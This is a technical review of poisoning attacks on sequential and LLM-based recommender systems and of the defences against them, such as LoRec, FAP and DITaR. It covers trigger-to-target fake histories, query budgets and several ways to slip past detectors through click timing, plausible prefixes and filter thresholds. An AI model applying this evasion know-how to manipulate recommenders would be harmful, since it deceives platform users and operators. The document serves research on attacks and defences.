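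They measure success by lift, which is the target's hit rate in the poisoned model minus its hit rate in the clean one, in percentage points. Both models are tested on the same histories, all of which end in the trigger. In the warm-up test, the trigger raised the lift from 0.1 points to 43.3. That test used top-ten lists on Industrial with 1% poison, and its fake histories began with random items.

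The main experiments keep the trigger fixed and vary the prefix. The prefixes use random items, popular items, items that real users chose together with the target, or items from an adapted version of DDSP. The table shows the lift in the top ten.

| Dataset, budget | Random items, no trigger | Random prefix and trigger | Best other prefix and trigger | AlignPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial, 0.5% | 0.3 | 19.9 | 22.7 | 36.7 |
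| Industrial, 1% | 0.1 | 43.3 | 43.9 | 52.4 |
| Office, 0.5% | 0.0 | 15.0 | 11.5 | 21.5 |
| Office, 1% | 0.0 | 33.5 | 11.9 | 33.9 |
| MicroLens, 0.5% | 0.0 | 11.3 | 9.3 | 23.2 |
| MicroLens, 1% | 1.3 | 9.8 | 6.9 | 23.0 |

AlignPoison has the highest lift in every row. Its biggest lead is on Industrial with a 0.5% budget, where it reaches 36.7 points against 22.7 for popular prefixes. On Office with a 1% budget, it nearly ties with random prefixes, 33.9 points to 33.5, and random prefixes do slightly better in lists of three and five. A bigger budget does not always help, since the lift on MicroLens is about the same at both budgets.

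The attack needs very few fake histories. The 0.5% budget is shared by all the trigger-target pairs, and it is unclear from the published settings whether it is a percentage of users or of training examples. One processed dataset, apparently Industrial, has 7,694 users. With 20 pairs, the budget would allow about two fake histories per pair if it is based on users, or nine if it is based on the 36,619 training interactions. A few repetitions may be enough because strong patterns are rare in Amazon's review data, as they were in the Beauty dataset.

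It also needs far fewer queries than model extraction. On MicroLens at 0.5%, a budget of 100 queries gave a top-ten lift of 22.5 points, against 23.2 without a limit. Even 20 queries gave 18.4, well above the 11.3 for random prefixes. If these budgets cover the whole attack, an attacker could collect the lists by hand in an afternoon, whereas copying a recommender took at least tens of thousands of lists. The budget may instead apply to each trigger, but even then 20 triggers would need only 2,000 queries.

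Zhang and colleagues repeated the MicroLens test with another language model, Llama-3.2-1B, as the victim. AlignPoison again did best, with a lift of 18.7 points in the top ten against 13.6 for random prefixes, but its lead over random prefixes shrank from 11.9 points to 5.1. The attack therefore works on more than one language model, but both victims generate semantic IDs, so the test does not show whether generative recommenders are more vulnerable than SASRec.

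Some of the published figures for the competing attacks are oddly regular. On the Industrial dataset with a 1% budget, popular prefixes and prefixes of co-occurring items have identical lifts at all five list lengths. DDSP prefixes beat random ones by exactly 0.6 points in lists of 10, 20 and 50, at both budgets. Independent measurements are unlikely to agree this closely, and the results have no error bars, so the size of AlignPoison's lead over these attacks is uncertain. The version of DDSP tested is also a loose adaptation. It looks up the items nearest to optimised vectors, while the original builds each sequence from a surrogate's recommendations.

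### The last step and the prefix

A random prefix followed by the trigger achieves 66% of AlignPoison's lift on average, ranging from 43% to 99% depending on the dataset and budget. This suggests that about two thirds of the effect comes from the step from trigger to target, and the rest from choosing a good prefix. The choice of prefix matters most on MicroLens, where it accounts for more than half of the lift, and least on Office at a 1% budget, where it adds almost nothing.

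The estimate is rough because a random prefix may itself weaken the attack. Zhang and colleagues did not test a fake history with only the trigger and the target, which would have shown how much the last step achieves alone. They did vary the length of the optimised prefix on MicroLens, where the top-ten lift was 17.5 points with one item, 23.2 with two and 23.6 with three.

Choosing the prefix well requires both the trigger's rank and the prefix's popularity. On Office at 0.5%, AlignPoison, which uses both, had a lift of 16.6 points in the top three. The lift was 11.2 points with prefixes chosen by the trigger's rank alone, 10.0 with random prefixes, and 4.8 with prefixes chosen by popularity alone. Popular prefixes therefore reduced the lift unless the trigger also fitted them. This may explain why the attack with popular prefixes had a lift of only 5.0 points in the top ten on Office at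 1%.

It is less clear how much of the effect comes from order. Adding the trigger to a random history changes both which items it contains and which item comes just before the target, so the comparison of 0.1 with 43.3 points combines the effects of the trigger's presence and its position. Testing a fake history with the trigger first, then the prefix, then the target would separate the two effects. IndirectAD shows that co-occurrence alone can carry a promotion from one item to another in models that ignore order. The results of Ding and colleagues make it likely that position matters a great deal in a sequential model, but they concern real purchases.

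### How many visitors see the target

All the lifts apply only to visitors who have just looked at the trigger. Zhang and colleagues took test histories that contained the trigger and cut them off right after it, so the attack should work in every test case. The effect on all visitors is the lift multiplied by the share of histories that end in the trigger. If that share is 1%, a lift of 36.7 points adds about 0.37 points overall.

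They do not report the share, but they give some counts. On MicroLens, each trigger occurs roughly 300 to 500 times in a training set of 37,842 interactions, or about 1%. If the trigger's share of final clicks matches its share of all interactions, the 23.2-point lift amounts to 0.2 to 0.3 points overall. The most popular trigger on Industrial occurs more than 2,300 times among 36,619 interactions, which would make its share about 6% and the overall gain about 2 points.

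DDSP put its target in the top ten for 4% to 6% of SASRec's users with a 1% budget. The 52.4-point lift on Industrial would match this only if 8% to 11% of histories ended in the trigger. The comparison is loose because the victim models and datasets differ. A seller may prefer the smaller audience if people who have just looked at a caliper are more likely to buy the target. Someone who clicks on ten items in a visit also has ten chances to land on the trigger, so more people would see the target at some point than the share of histories ending in the trigger implies.

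It is also unclear to what extent the promotion is limited to histories that contain the trigger. Zhang and colleagues built a second test set of histories without the trigger but published no target hit rates for it. They acknowledge that their measure can't show that the increase occurs only in triggered histories. Since items share tokens, the model may also recommend the target to people who have looked at products similar to the trigger, which would help the seller but make the attack less selective.

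For histories that do not end in a trigger, the paper reports how often the user's true next item appeared in the top ten recommendations. This hit rate stayed about the same on Industrial and Office, but on MicroLens it fell from 0.06 to 0.04 at the 0.5% budget. The paper describes this drop as minor, although it is about a third of the original value. The paper does not report accuracy for histories that do end in a trigger, where the target displaces other items. A standard detector found almost none of the fake users.

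### Changing the text as well

An attacker who can also edit item descriptions has more options against recommenders that use them as input. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) argues that rewriting a target's description takes far fewer resources than injecting large numbers of fake profiles. Two attacks from 2026 combine description rewriting with fake profiles, though neither targets a recommender that uses semantic IDs.

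In *VENOMREC*, Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026) attack a recommender that reads text and images and generates the recommended items. Their attacker controls 0.1% of the users, adds an unpopular target to their histories, and edits the text and images they upload so that the target resembles bestsellers in its category. On Amazon's clothing data, fake interactions alone put the target in the top 20 for 26.7% of users, and the full attack does so for 71.7%. The figures for the top five are 1.4% and 11.6%, so most of the gain is in positions 6 to 20. The clean model places the true next item in its top ten 22% of the time, which is suspiciously high for a catalogue of 23,033 products. The evaluation probably ranked items against only a small sample of the catalogue.

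*Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (April 2026) presents PUDA, an attack on a language model that reads item titles under instructions the attacker can't see. PUDA infers the instructions by trial and error, trains a smaller language model as a surrogate, and uses a third model to rewrite the target item's title in the style of items that do well. Each fake sequence starts with a popular item. PUDA then repeatedly adds the candidate that brings the sequence's text closest to that of an average real history, so the target item isn't guaranteed to appear. With 2% fake users, or about 800 accounts, the top-ten hit rate of unpopular target items on Beauty rose from 0.0105% to 0.0405%, which is an increase from about four to 16 of 40,226 users. On Goodreads, a log of book readers, the rate stayed at zero.

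## How the order of clicks hides or exposes a fake sequence

Wang and colleagues list invisibility as a constraint on attackers, along with knowledge and cost, since poison can do more damage the longer it stays in the log. The log shows which items a fake account interacted with, in what order, and when. The items can look normal even when the order and timing look odd. Published tests of fake sequences mostly examine the items.

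### The same items in another order

Suppose a customer of an outdoor shop looks at a tent, a sleeping mat, a stove, a gas cartridge and a lantern, in that order, and a fake account looks at the same five products in a scrambled order. A detector that receives only the set of items each account viewed gets identical data for both.

A next-item model can separate them. The operator takes a clean model, meaning one trained before the attack, and averages the log-probabilities of the steps in a history $x$ of $n$ items:

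$$\bar\ell(x) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

If each of the customer's steps has a probability of 0.05 and each of the fake account's steps has a probability of 0.001, their average log-probabilities are −3.0 and −6.9. Over four steps, the customer's history is then about six million times as likely as the fake one. Items drawn uniformly at random from a catalogue of 10,000 would average −9.2.

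A long history can hide one odd step. Nine steps of probability 0.05 and one of 0.0001 have an average log probability of −3.6, which is close to the customer's score. With only two ordinary steps, the same odd step lowers the average to −5.1. The operator could check the least likely step in each history instead, but real people also make strange jumps. If one real step in 20 were that unlikely, this rule would flag 37% of customers who make nine steps.

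How easily click order exposes a fake history also depends on the dataset. Shuffling real histories hurt SASRec's predictions far more on the 30Music listening logs than on Steam, so a scrambled fake history should be much easier to spot in 30Music.

### Which steps have to be surprising

A fake history has to contain at least one step to which the clean model gives a low probability, or the model would learn nothing new from it. With the usual softmax loss, a training pair pushes up the target's score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives the target. The push is 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9, 0.95 when $p$ is 0.05, and 0.999 when $p$ is 0.001, so making the target less likely than one in 20 adds at most about 5% to the push. An obscure target is already that unlikely after almost any item, so the attacker can pick a fairly natural neighbour for it. The steps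 that don't lead to the target can all be ordinary.

The main methods differ in how many unlikely steps they produce.

| Attack | Items around the target | Steps that a clean model should find unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating pattern (Yue and colleagues) | Items after which the surrogate rates the target as unlikely | Nearly all |
| DDSP (Zhao and colleagues) | The surrogate's own recommendations, with a bonus for variety | Mainly the step to the target |
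| AlignPoison (Zhang and colleagues) | A prefix after which the victim recommends the trigger | The last one, from trigger to target |

DDSP's sequences look more natural to the attacker than to the operator. Zhao and colleagues generate them with a surrogate they have already trained to favour the target, so the surrogate gives the step to the target a high probability that a clean model would not.

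In the tests by Yue and colleagues, unlikely fillers worked better than fillers similar to the target, while in the AlignPoison experiments, plausible prefixes worked better than random ones. These seemingly conflicting results can both be right because Yue and colleagues varied the item directly before the target, while the AlignPoison tests kept that item fixed and varied the ones before it.

The closest measure of how much stealth weakens an attack comes from CREAT, the attack by Su and colleagues that inserts the target item into real histories. When its agent chose positions only for stealth, the attack kept most of its hit rate on Beauty but lost most of it on MovieLens-1M. Stealth may therefore weaken an attack only a little in sparse data but a lot in dense data, though the published figures for this test are inconsistent.

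Yue and colleagues concede that their alternating pattern "seems detectable". They suggest using fewer targets, or mixing in noise or generated clicks that resemble a real user's. They did not measure how well these changes would hide the attack or how much they would weaken it.

On Beauty, an operator could notice the original version without looking at the order of clicks. If each of the 402 fake accounts makes 50 clicks and draws half of them from the 25 targets, it clicks on about 64% of the targets. Each target then gains clicks from about 257 new accounts, while the average product has fewer than seven clicks. Noise would break up the alternation, but only removing target clicks would lower these numbers.

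### LOKI's test of sequence lengths

Zhang and colleagues limited the number of clicks per fake account to make LOKI hard to notice. They plotted the lengths of the histories in the Beauty data before and after adding the fake ones. Because the two distributions looked similar, they concluded that platform operators would not notice the attack.

This comparison was almost bound to show little change, because the 671 fake accounts made up 2.9% of all accounts after the attack and could shift at most 2.9% of the distribution, however strange their histories were. An operator would instead look for unusual accounts or groups of accounts. For example, if 1% of real customers had exactly 15 actions, adding 671 fake accounts with 15 actions each would quadruple the number of accounts of that length. The lengths also don't show which items the accounts chose or in what order.

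### What FAP can and cannot detect

The AlignPoison paper tests Fraudulent Action Propagation (FAP), a detector that Zhang, Tan and colleagues designed in *Catch the Black Sheep* to find fake reviewers whatever strategy they use. In the AlignPoison test, FAP works on a graph that links each account to the items it interacted with. It starts from a few suspicious accounts, spreads suspicion to their items and then to the other accounts linked to those items, and repeats.

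This mainly exposes accounts that share rare items with a suspicious account. In a simplified version, suppose a suspicious account with a score of 1 has visited a bestseller with 1,000 visitors and an obscure product with four. If the score is split evenly between the two products and then among each product's visitors, each visitor to the obscure product receives 0.125 and each visitor to the bestseller receives 0.0005.

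Zhang and colleagues started from five accounts, chosen by activity, number of items and rarity of items, and ran 100 rounds. They set the threshold so that FAP would flag 1% of real users. FAP then caught between 0.0% and 1.2% of the fake users, averaging 0.4% over the 12 tests. Flagging 1% of accounts at random would catch about 1% of the fake users, so FAP was no better than chance.

The result may depend heavily on the starting accounts. All fake histories that promote the same target share that obscure item, which has only one to five real clicks on MicroLens. FAP exploits this kind of connection, but it has to start from one of the fake accounts. With at most four clicks each, mainly on popular items, these accounts would rarely have stood out in a selection by activity or rarity. An operator who had already confirmed one fake account could start from it, but Zhang and colleagues did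 not test this.

The standard graph contains no order, since shuffling a history leaves its links unchanged. A second version gives each item one node for its appearances in a history and another for when it is the item to predict. This separates the target, which comes last, from the items before it, but doesn't record the order of those items. With this version, FAP caught slightly more fakes on Industrial (1.2% instead of 0.6% at the smaller budget) and about the same number on the other two datasets.

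The 0.5% budget is probably a share of the training examples rather than of the users, because a catch rate of 0.6% in a single run requires at least 154 fakes. A 0.5% share of the 7,694 users in what appears to be the Industrial dataset would be about 38 fakes, and catching one of them would give a rate of 2.6%. As a share of the training examples, the budget works out at about nine fake histories per trigger and target.

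Zhang and colleagues removed every user with fewer than five interactions from the Amazon data, then added fake histories of at most four items. Applying the same filter again after the attack is a much simpler check, and it would have deleted all the fakes if each fake account has only one such history. An attacker could easily get around this with a three-item prefix, which brings the history to five items and worked about as well on MicroLens.

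Newer detectors for fake ratings don't use order either. The detector in *Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?*, by Feng, Yang and colleagues, links two accounts if they have rated at least a certain number of the same items. Two AlignPoison accounts with the same target may share only the trigger and the target, so a minimum of three shared items would leave them unconnected. Feng and colleagues also warn that false alarms from earlier graph-based detectors rise sharply when an attack is extremely small.

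### Distances inside the model

The other AlignPoison test uses order because it works on the recommender's internal representation of a history, the average of the vectors from the model's last layer. It computes the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far that average lies from the centre of the clean histories relative to their spread in that direction. If clean histories spread ten times as widely in one direction as in another, a fake has to lie ten times as far out in the wide direction to look equally unusual.

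The score for this test, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen fake history lies farther out than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Fake histories | Office | Industrial | MicroLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon (popular items) | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| AlignPoison | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

AlignPoison's histories are harder to separate from clean ones than bandwagon histories are, but they still differ. That difference alone would be of little use in practice. If both groups' distances followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.67 would mean catching about 4% of the fakes at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with about 33% for an AUROC of 0.91. Among 10,000 histories with 100 AlignPoison fakes, the operator would inspect about 103 flagged histories to find four fakes.

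The test also leaves out the most suspicious step, the one from trigger to target, which seems to produce about two thirds of the attack's effect. Zhang and colleagues computed the vectors from only the prefix and the trigger, the part of the history that AlignPoison is designed to make look natural.

### Counting a step across accounts

One person going from a caliper to a hose clamp isn't suspicious, but an attacker has to repeat such a step to change the model. In the example with ten fake sessions, 110 sessions pass through item A and ten of them continue to the target T. If a clean model gives that step a probability of 0.0001, the expected count in 110 sessions is about 0.01. Ten occurrences are far more than chance would produce, even if each account looks harmless by itself.

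The operator has to use a model trained before the attack for this comparison. A model that was retrained on the poisoned log and learned the new frequencies would give the step from A to T a probability of 9.1% (a log-probability of −2.4). The planted step would then look more normal than the outdoor customer's real steps. A slow attack could also contaminate the older model.

This check can catch AlignPoison, which varies the prefixes but always repeats the step from trigger to target. The alternating attack on Beauty could avoid it by using many different fillers. That attack makes about 10,000 steps to targets, and there are more than 1.3 million possible pairs of filler and target, so few steps need to occur twice. But the targets' total clicks still jump, however many different steps the attack uses.

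An advertisement or a bundle offer can also produce a repeated new step, so such a step doesn't prove fraud. Nobody appears to have tested a detector of this kind on the published attacks, although LoRec, a 2024 defence, assesses whole histories.

### Fake clicks on real shopping sites

Operators already face a simpler version of trigger-based poisoning, the "Ride Item's Coattails" attack, in which groups of accounts click on popular products and a low-quality one so that the recommender associates them. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) analysed these false clicks in *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems* and developed a detector, which they report worked quickly and effectively on real shopping data.

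*Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that searches for near-bicliques. In a biclique, every account in a group has clicked on every item in a set, and a near-biclique may lack a few of those links. Ordinary customers seldom overlap that much. In one example, three fraudsters each click on the same three popular products and the same low-quality one, which produces all 12 possible links.

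Yu and colleagues object that this detector ignores attributes such as the number of purchases and needs manual adjustment. Their own system repeatedly removes accounts with too few items and items with too few accounts until only a densely connected core remains. It records which accounts and items survive at different thresholds, combines this with their attributes, groups similar customers, and learns from known cases of fraud. On Taobao's coattails attack, it improved the F1 score by at least 13.83% over earlier methods. F1 combines the share of fraud found with the share of alarms that are correct.

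Both systems analyze the links between accounts and items and ignore the order of the clicks. They should still detect the alternating attack, because its 402 accounts each click most of the same 25 targets. AlignPoison would be harder for them to detect because about nine accounts share a trigger and a target but have different prefixes, and it is not unusual for a group of accounts to overlap on only two items when one is a bestseller.

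### Clock times

Yu and colleagues point out that fraudsters have to create many fake links in a relatively short time. This can expose a target even if every fake history contains it only once. Suppose an obscure product normally gets 3.5 clicks a week, and an attacker adds 224, the number DDSP would need on Beauty with one target click per account. The extra clicks would be impossible to miss if they all arrived in one week. Spreading them over three months would raise the weekly count to about 21, which is still more than nine standard deviations above normal if clicks arrive independently. Spreading them over a year would raise it to about eight, a count that 2.7% of such products reach in any given week by chance. The year's total would still more than double, but demand for a product can easily change that much.

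An attacker can make the click times within a single account look human by recording the pauses in their own browsing and replaying them with some variation. Hiding coordination across many accounts is harder, because natural pauses within each visit do not stop the target item's total clicks from rising.

No attack on sequential recommenders appears to generate timestamps. Yue and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and the papers on LOKI and AlignPoison all order real histories by time, but their fake histories are lists of items without times. Research on detection has a similar gap. In Feng and colleagues' work, real records include a timestamp, while synthetic attack records contain only the user, item and rating. The published claims of stealth therefore don't cover bursts, and anyone testing a burst detector on these attacks would first have to invent the times.

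### When the operator retrains

An attacker who does not know when the operator will retrain the model also has trouble timing the clicks. Fake clicks made all at once will be in the log by the next retraining, but if that is weeks away, the operator has time to find and delete them.

A slower attack may never reach full strength. Suppose the operator trains only on the last month of data, which contains 100 real sessions with item A. Ten fake sessions that month would give the target 9% of the clicks that follow A. If the attacker spread the ten over ten months, each training set would contain only one, and the target's share would be 1%. To keep it at 9%, the attacker would need ten new sessions every month, or 100 over the ten months.

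Retraining can also cut a fake history short. AlignPoison puts the target last, so if the operator retrains just before the final click, the history only strengthens the link from the prefix to the trigger. The risk is small when an account makes all its clicks within a few minutes, but grows if the attacker spreads them over days to make them look natural.

A similar problem arises if the operator sets aside recent clicks to test the model. Yue and colleagues keep the last two items of each real history out of training, as do the LOKI experiments. If an operator did this for every account, AlignPoison's trigger and target would both drop out of the training data. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by adding the fake histories after dividing the data. On a live site, the attacker could add two more clicks after the target in each account, but would have to make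 those clicks plausible too.

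## Defences: robust training and repair, 2022 to 2026

An operator who cannot find every fake account can still train the recommender to give suspicious histories less weight, or repair it after somebody finds the fakes. The value of these defences depends partly on how much harm fake users do when nobody has deliberately chosen their clicks.

### Fake users without a plan

Betello, in *The Role of Fake Users in Sequential Recommender Systems* (2024), added four kinds of fake user to the training data of SASRec and GRU4Rec. The fake users clicked on random items, mostly popular items, mostly unpopular items, or films of a single genre. There were 1% to 20% as many fake users as real ones, and their histories had the same average length. The datasets were two versions of MovieLens, plus Foursquare's records of visits to places in New York and Tokyo.

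Accuracy for real users barely changed. With GRU4Rec on the smaller MovieLens set and on Tokyo, it fell slowly as the number of fake users grew, by roughly 8% at most. Some fake users even seemed to improve accuracy, which rose slightly for SASRec on MovieLens-1M with single-genre fakes and on New York with fakes who preferred unpopular places.

The recommendation lists changed much more. Betello measured this partly with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. The index was about 0.35 for GRU4Rec on MovieLens-1M, so only about ten of a user's 20 recommendations stayed the same. For SASRec on the Tokyo dataset, the old and new lists shared almost no items.

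Accuracy metrics can miss such changes because they depend only on the rank of one item per user. If the true next item stays in third place while the other 19 items change, the user's NDCG@20 stays at 0.5. The accuracy scores may also be too coarse to show much change. SASRec's top-ten hit rate on MovieLens-1M was about 0.77, which suggests that the true next film was ranked against a small random sample of films rather than the full catalogue.

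It is less clear that the fake users caused the changes. Two training runs on the same data can produce different lists because they start from different random numbers, and Betello reports no comparison between two clean models. On MovieLens-1M, the Jaccard index stayed between about 0.34 and 0.365 whether there were 1% or 20% fake users. If the fake users were the main cause, twenty times as many should have changed the lists more.

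The fake users hardly affected the overall popularity of the recommended items. On the smaller MovieLens set, popular films made up 5.73% of recommendations without fake users, 5.68% with fake users who preferred popular films, and 5.45% with fake users who preferred unpopular ones. This should give an operator little reassurance, because an attack that put one target item into one in every 100 lists of 20 items would change such a share by at most 0.05 percentage points.

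### LoRec: asking a language model about each customer

*LoRec* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reduces the influence of suspicious users during training. A detector trained on one kind of fake user may miss another, so LoRec adds a language model's general knowledge of fraud, with the aim of also defending against attacks the operator has never seen.

LoRec uses two sources of information about a user, one of which is the recommender itself. At each position in the user's history, LoRec joins the item's vector to the vector the recommender uses to predict the next item. An attention network condenses these joined vectors into one, and a small network turns that into an estimate $p_u$, between 0 and 1, of how likely user $u$ is to be a fraudster. This estimate can depend on the order of the clicks because the predictions and the attention network both depend on it.

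The other source is Llama 2, an open-weight language model. LoRec gives it the titles and other details of the user's items, in order, and prompts it to estimate how likely the user is to be a fraudster. LoRec then converts the model's output into a vector, rather than using a written verdict, and trains the attention network to produce a similar vector.

The training also needs examples of fraud, so the operator generates known fakes, equal to 10% of the users, and labels them 1. Everyone in the real log is labelled 0, although some may be undetected fakes. Because these labels are unreliable, an additional term is meant to prevent overconfident estimates by keeping them away from 0 and 1. The formula as printed would push the estimates towards 0 and 1, so it is presumably missing a minus sign.

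LoRec then adjusts each user's influence repeatedly while the recommender trains. Every user starts with the same number of points, $\hat\xi$. In each round, users whose estimate is above the average lose one point, and the others share the lost points equally. A user with $\xi_u$ points has the training weight

$$w_u = \frac{\sigma(\xi_u)}{\sigma(\hat\xi)},$$

where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose everyone starts with two points, and a fifth of the users are above average in each round. Those users lose a point, and the rest gain a quarter of a point. After five rounds above average, a user has −3 points and a weight of 0.05. A real customer who is above average in only two rounds out of ten gets all the lost points back.

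The gradual adjustment therefore limits the harm from occasional mistakes, but not from repeated ones. A customer with unusual tastes might be rated more suspicious than average in every round and lose nearly all influence on the model. Zhang and colleagues report that overall accuracy hardly changed. On MIND, a log of news reading, the hit rate in the top ten without an attack was 11.3% both with and without LoRec. They do not report accuracy separately for the real users whose weights were reduced.

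### LoRec's results

The main victim model was a version of SASRec that represents items by their text. The other datasets were Amazon reviews of games and of art supplies. Each attack promoted five very unpopular items with 1% fake users. The random attack mixes the targets with random items, and the bandwagon attack mixes them with popular ones. DP and Rev are optimised attacks, but neither was designed for sequential recommenders. The table shows the percentage of users whose top 50 included a given target, first without a defence and then with LoRec.

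| Dataset | Random | Bandwagon | DP | Rev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.889, 0.068 | 0.904, 0.105 | 0.458, 0.103 | 0.858, 0.080 |
| Arts | 5.646, 0.576 | 4.078, 0.436 | 1.978, 0.440 | Ran out of memory |
| MIND | 0.215, 0.005 | 0.259, 0.012 | 0.099, 0.004 | Ran out of memory |

LoRec removed between 78% and 98% of the targets' exposure. On Games, the random attack put each target in front of about 547 of the 61,521 users, and LoRec reduced this to about 42. GraphRfi, an older detector given the same labelled fakes, hardly helped against the bandwagon attack on Games (0.895%) and made the DP attack slightly more successful (0.506%).

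On Arts, the paper reports that LoRec's exposure was on average 51.63% below that of the best competing defence, but the figures in its table imply about 82%. The printed percentages seem to be 1 minus LoRec's exposure, rather than 1 minus the ratio of LoRec's exposure to the competitor's.

LoRec also worked with other recommenders. For GRU4Rec on Arts, it reduced the bandwagon attack's exposure from 7.0% to 0.36%. The improvement was smallest for FMLPRec, which is built from simple network layers and filters and was already hard to attack. On Games, LoRec only halved DP's exposure for this model, from 0.143% to 0.071%.

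Both sources of information contributed. With only the language model's output, exposure under the bandwagon attack on Games was 0.235%, compared with 0.105% for the complete system. The language model helped more against DP than against the bandwagon attack. This fits its purpose of handling unfamiliar attacks, because the labelled fakes were bandwagon histories.

### Would it catch a sequence built to look likely?

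Zhang and colleagues prove that fake users lose points on average and real users gain them, but only if the fakes' average estimate starts higher. The proof also relies on assumptions about how the estimates spread around their averages. An attacker who writes natural-looking histories is trying to break the condition on the averages.

DDSP might escape detection. Its surrogate recommends nearly every item in a fake sequence, so the victim's predictions should mostly match the clicks. LoRec learns from bandwagon fakes that mix largely unrelated products, so it may learn to detect an incoherence that DDSP's sequences lack. The language model might still detect something, since DDSP rewards variety and its sequences may include items from across the catalogue. AlignPoison's histories give it even less to detect, since an angle gauge, a caliper and a hose clamp look like an ordinary visit to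 a tool shop.

LoRec also scores one history at a time, so it cannot directly detect a step that many new accounts repeat. Because its recommender trains on the poisoned log, such a step may come to look normal.

The closest test is DP, which uses a poisoned model's predictions to choose its fake users' items. LoRec removed 78% of DP's exposure on Games and Arts and 96% on MIND. For the random and bandwagon attacks on Games and Arts, it removed 88% to 92%. More plausible items may therefore weaken LoRec without defeating it. A DDSP account would have to look ordinary quite consistently. In the example with a fifth of users above average, an account above average in half of ten rounds would end with a weight of 0.17.

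The tests give little evidence about whether LoRec uses the order of items to detect fakes. The items in a random or bandwagon history do not belong together in any order, so LoRec could have recognised these fakes from the items alone. Testing it on a scrambled copy of a real customer's history would show whether it also uses order.

### Training against substituted items

*Defending Substitution-Based Profile Pollution Attacks on Sequential Recommenders* (Yue, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who replaces items in a real user's history. The attacker finds the items the recommendations are most sensitive to and replaces up to two of them on MovieLens-1M, or one on other datasets. Each substitute must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original.

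During training, their simpler defence takes half the items in a history and replaces each one's vector with a random weighted average of the vectors of similar items. The model must still predict the same next item, so it learns not to depend on small differences.

The stronger defence, adversarial training, searches for mixtures of items that increase the model's prediction error. It represents an item as a list of weights, with 1 for the item itself and 0 for every other item in the catalogue. It then moves the weights in the direction that most increases the error, sets negative weights to 0, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. With three items, the weights might start at (1, 0, 0) and move by (−0.6, 0.8, 0) to (0.4, 0.8, 0), which rescales to (0.33, 0.67, 0). After three steps, the model trains on both the original history and the altered one.

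Across four recommenders and five datasets, substitutions raised the targets' NDCG@10 by an average of 0.091 without a defence and 0.055 after adversarial training, about 40% less. The defence reduced the gains of unpopular items most, by 74% on average, compared with 58% for moderately popular items and 27% for popular ones. Accuracy on unaltered histories stayed about the same for SASRec and BERT4Rec and fell by about 4% for NARM.

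This protection does not seem to carry over to injected users. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training lowered the targets' exposure in five of the ten combinations of attack and dataset but raised it in the other five. The bandwagon attack became more successful on all three datasets. On Games, for example, the targets' exposure rose from 0.904% to 1.170%.

The two attacks work at different times, which probably explains the result. Adversarial training teaches a model to give the same answer when somebody changes its input. A fake user supplies a wrong answer during training, and the defence treats it as correct. Adversarial training may even strengthen the attack by teaching the model to predict the target after many variations of the fake prefix. CREAT and similar attacks, which alter real histories in the training log, are an intermediate case. Adversarial training weakened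 them but did not stop them.

### DITaR: repairing a trained model

Even a good detector may find the fakes only after the model has learned from them. *Unbiased Rectification for Sequential Recommender Systems Under Fake Orders* (Qin, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes DITaR, which repairs the trained model without retraining it from scratch. The fake orders are false purchases inside real customers' histories. The experiments include three kinds: repeating one item several times, as in click farming; replacing an item with an unrelated one; and swapping two non-adjacent items.

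DITaR first looks for suspicious purchases by comparing two descriptions of a customer's history, one based mainly on which items customers choose together and the other on Llama 2's representation of the items' attributes. A real purchase should fit both. DITaR scores each purchase with a weighted sum of four measures: how far the two descriptions disagree, how far their predictions disagree, how unusual the item's popularity is, and how much the purchase breaks the local pattern of the sequence. The last measure can respond to a change in order even when the items are the same. DITaR flags purchases that score above a threshold.

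It then decides which of the flagged purchases to undo, using the influence function that LOKI used to design attacks. With $g_v$ as the gradient of the loss on clean validation data and $H$ as the Hessian, the influence of purchase $k$ is

$$I(k) = -g_v^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(k;\theta).$$

A positive value means that removing the purchase would make the model predict the validation data better. Suppose a model has learned an average of 3.0, while the clean validation data average 3.2. A fake value of 1 has an influence of 0.4 and counts as harmful because it pulls the model away from 3.2. A fake value of 4 has an influence of −0.2, so DITaR leaves it alone.

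Some fakes seem useful in this sense. In the experiments, swapped items improved accuracy, while unrelated items consistently reduced it and repetition had mixed effects. Qin and colleagues suggest that the swaps stop the model from relying on too rigid an order. CL4SRec similarly shuffles parts of histories on purpose.

DITaR reverses training on the harmful purchases by updating the model's parameters to increase the loss on them. It then takes a much smaller ordinary training step on clean data so that the model keeps what it learned from real customers. It repeats both steps while checking accuracy on the validation data.

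### Accuracy and time against retraining

The fakes made up 14% of the interactions on MovieLens-1M and 12% on Beauty, far more than a 1% attack would add. The table gives NDCG@10 for users' true next items, averaged over SASRec, GRU4Rec and BERT4Rec. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Dataset | Trained on clean data | Fakes deleted, then retrained | DITaR | Epochs: retraining, DITaR |
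|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 0.256 | 0.248 | 0.256 | 100 to 140, 5 |
| Beauty | 0.196 | 0.187 | 0.191 | 110 to 175, 5 |
| Yelp | 0.346 | 0.322 | 0.339 | 135 to 180, 5 |

DITaR was more accurate than retraining in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Retraining was at a disadvantage because each fake interaction had replaced a real purchase, so deleting it left a shorter history.

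A more serious problem is that the comparison omits the poisoned model's accuracy before repair. Without that figure, readers can't tell how much of DITaR's accuracy comes from the repair and how much the model had never lost. Altered versions of the repair can also do worse than retraining, which scored 0.197 for SASRec on Beauty. DITaR reached 0.203, but only 0.187 without the text-based description and 0.194 when it undid every flagged purchase.

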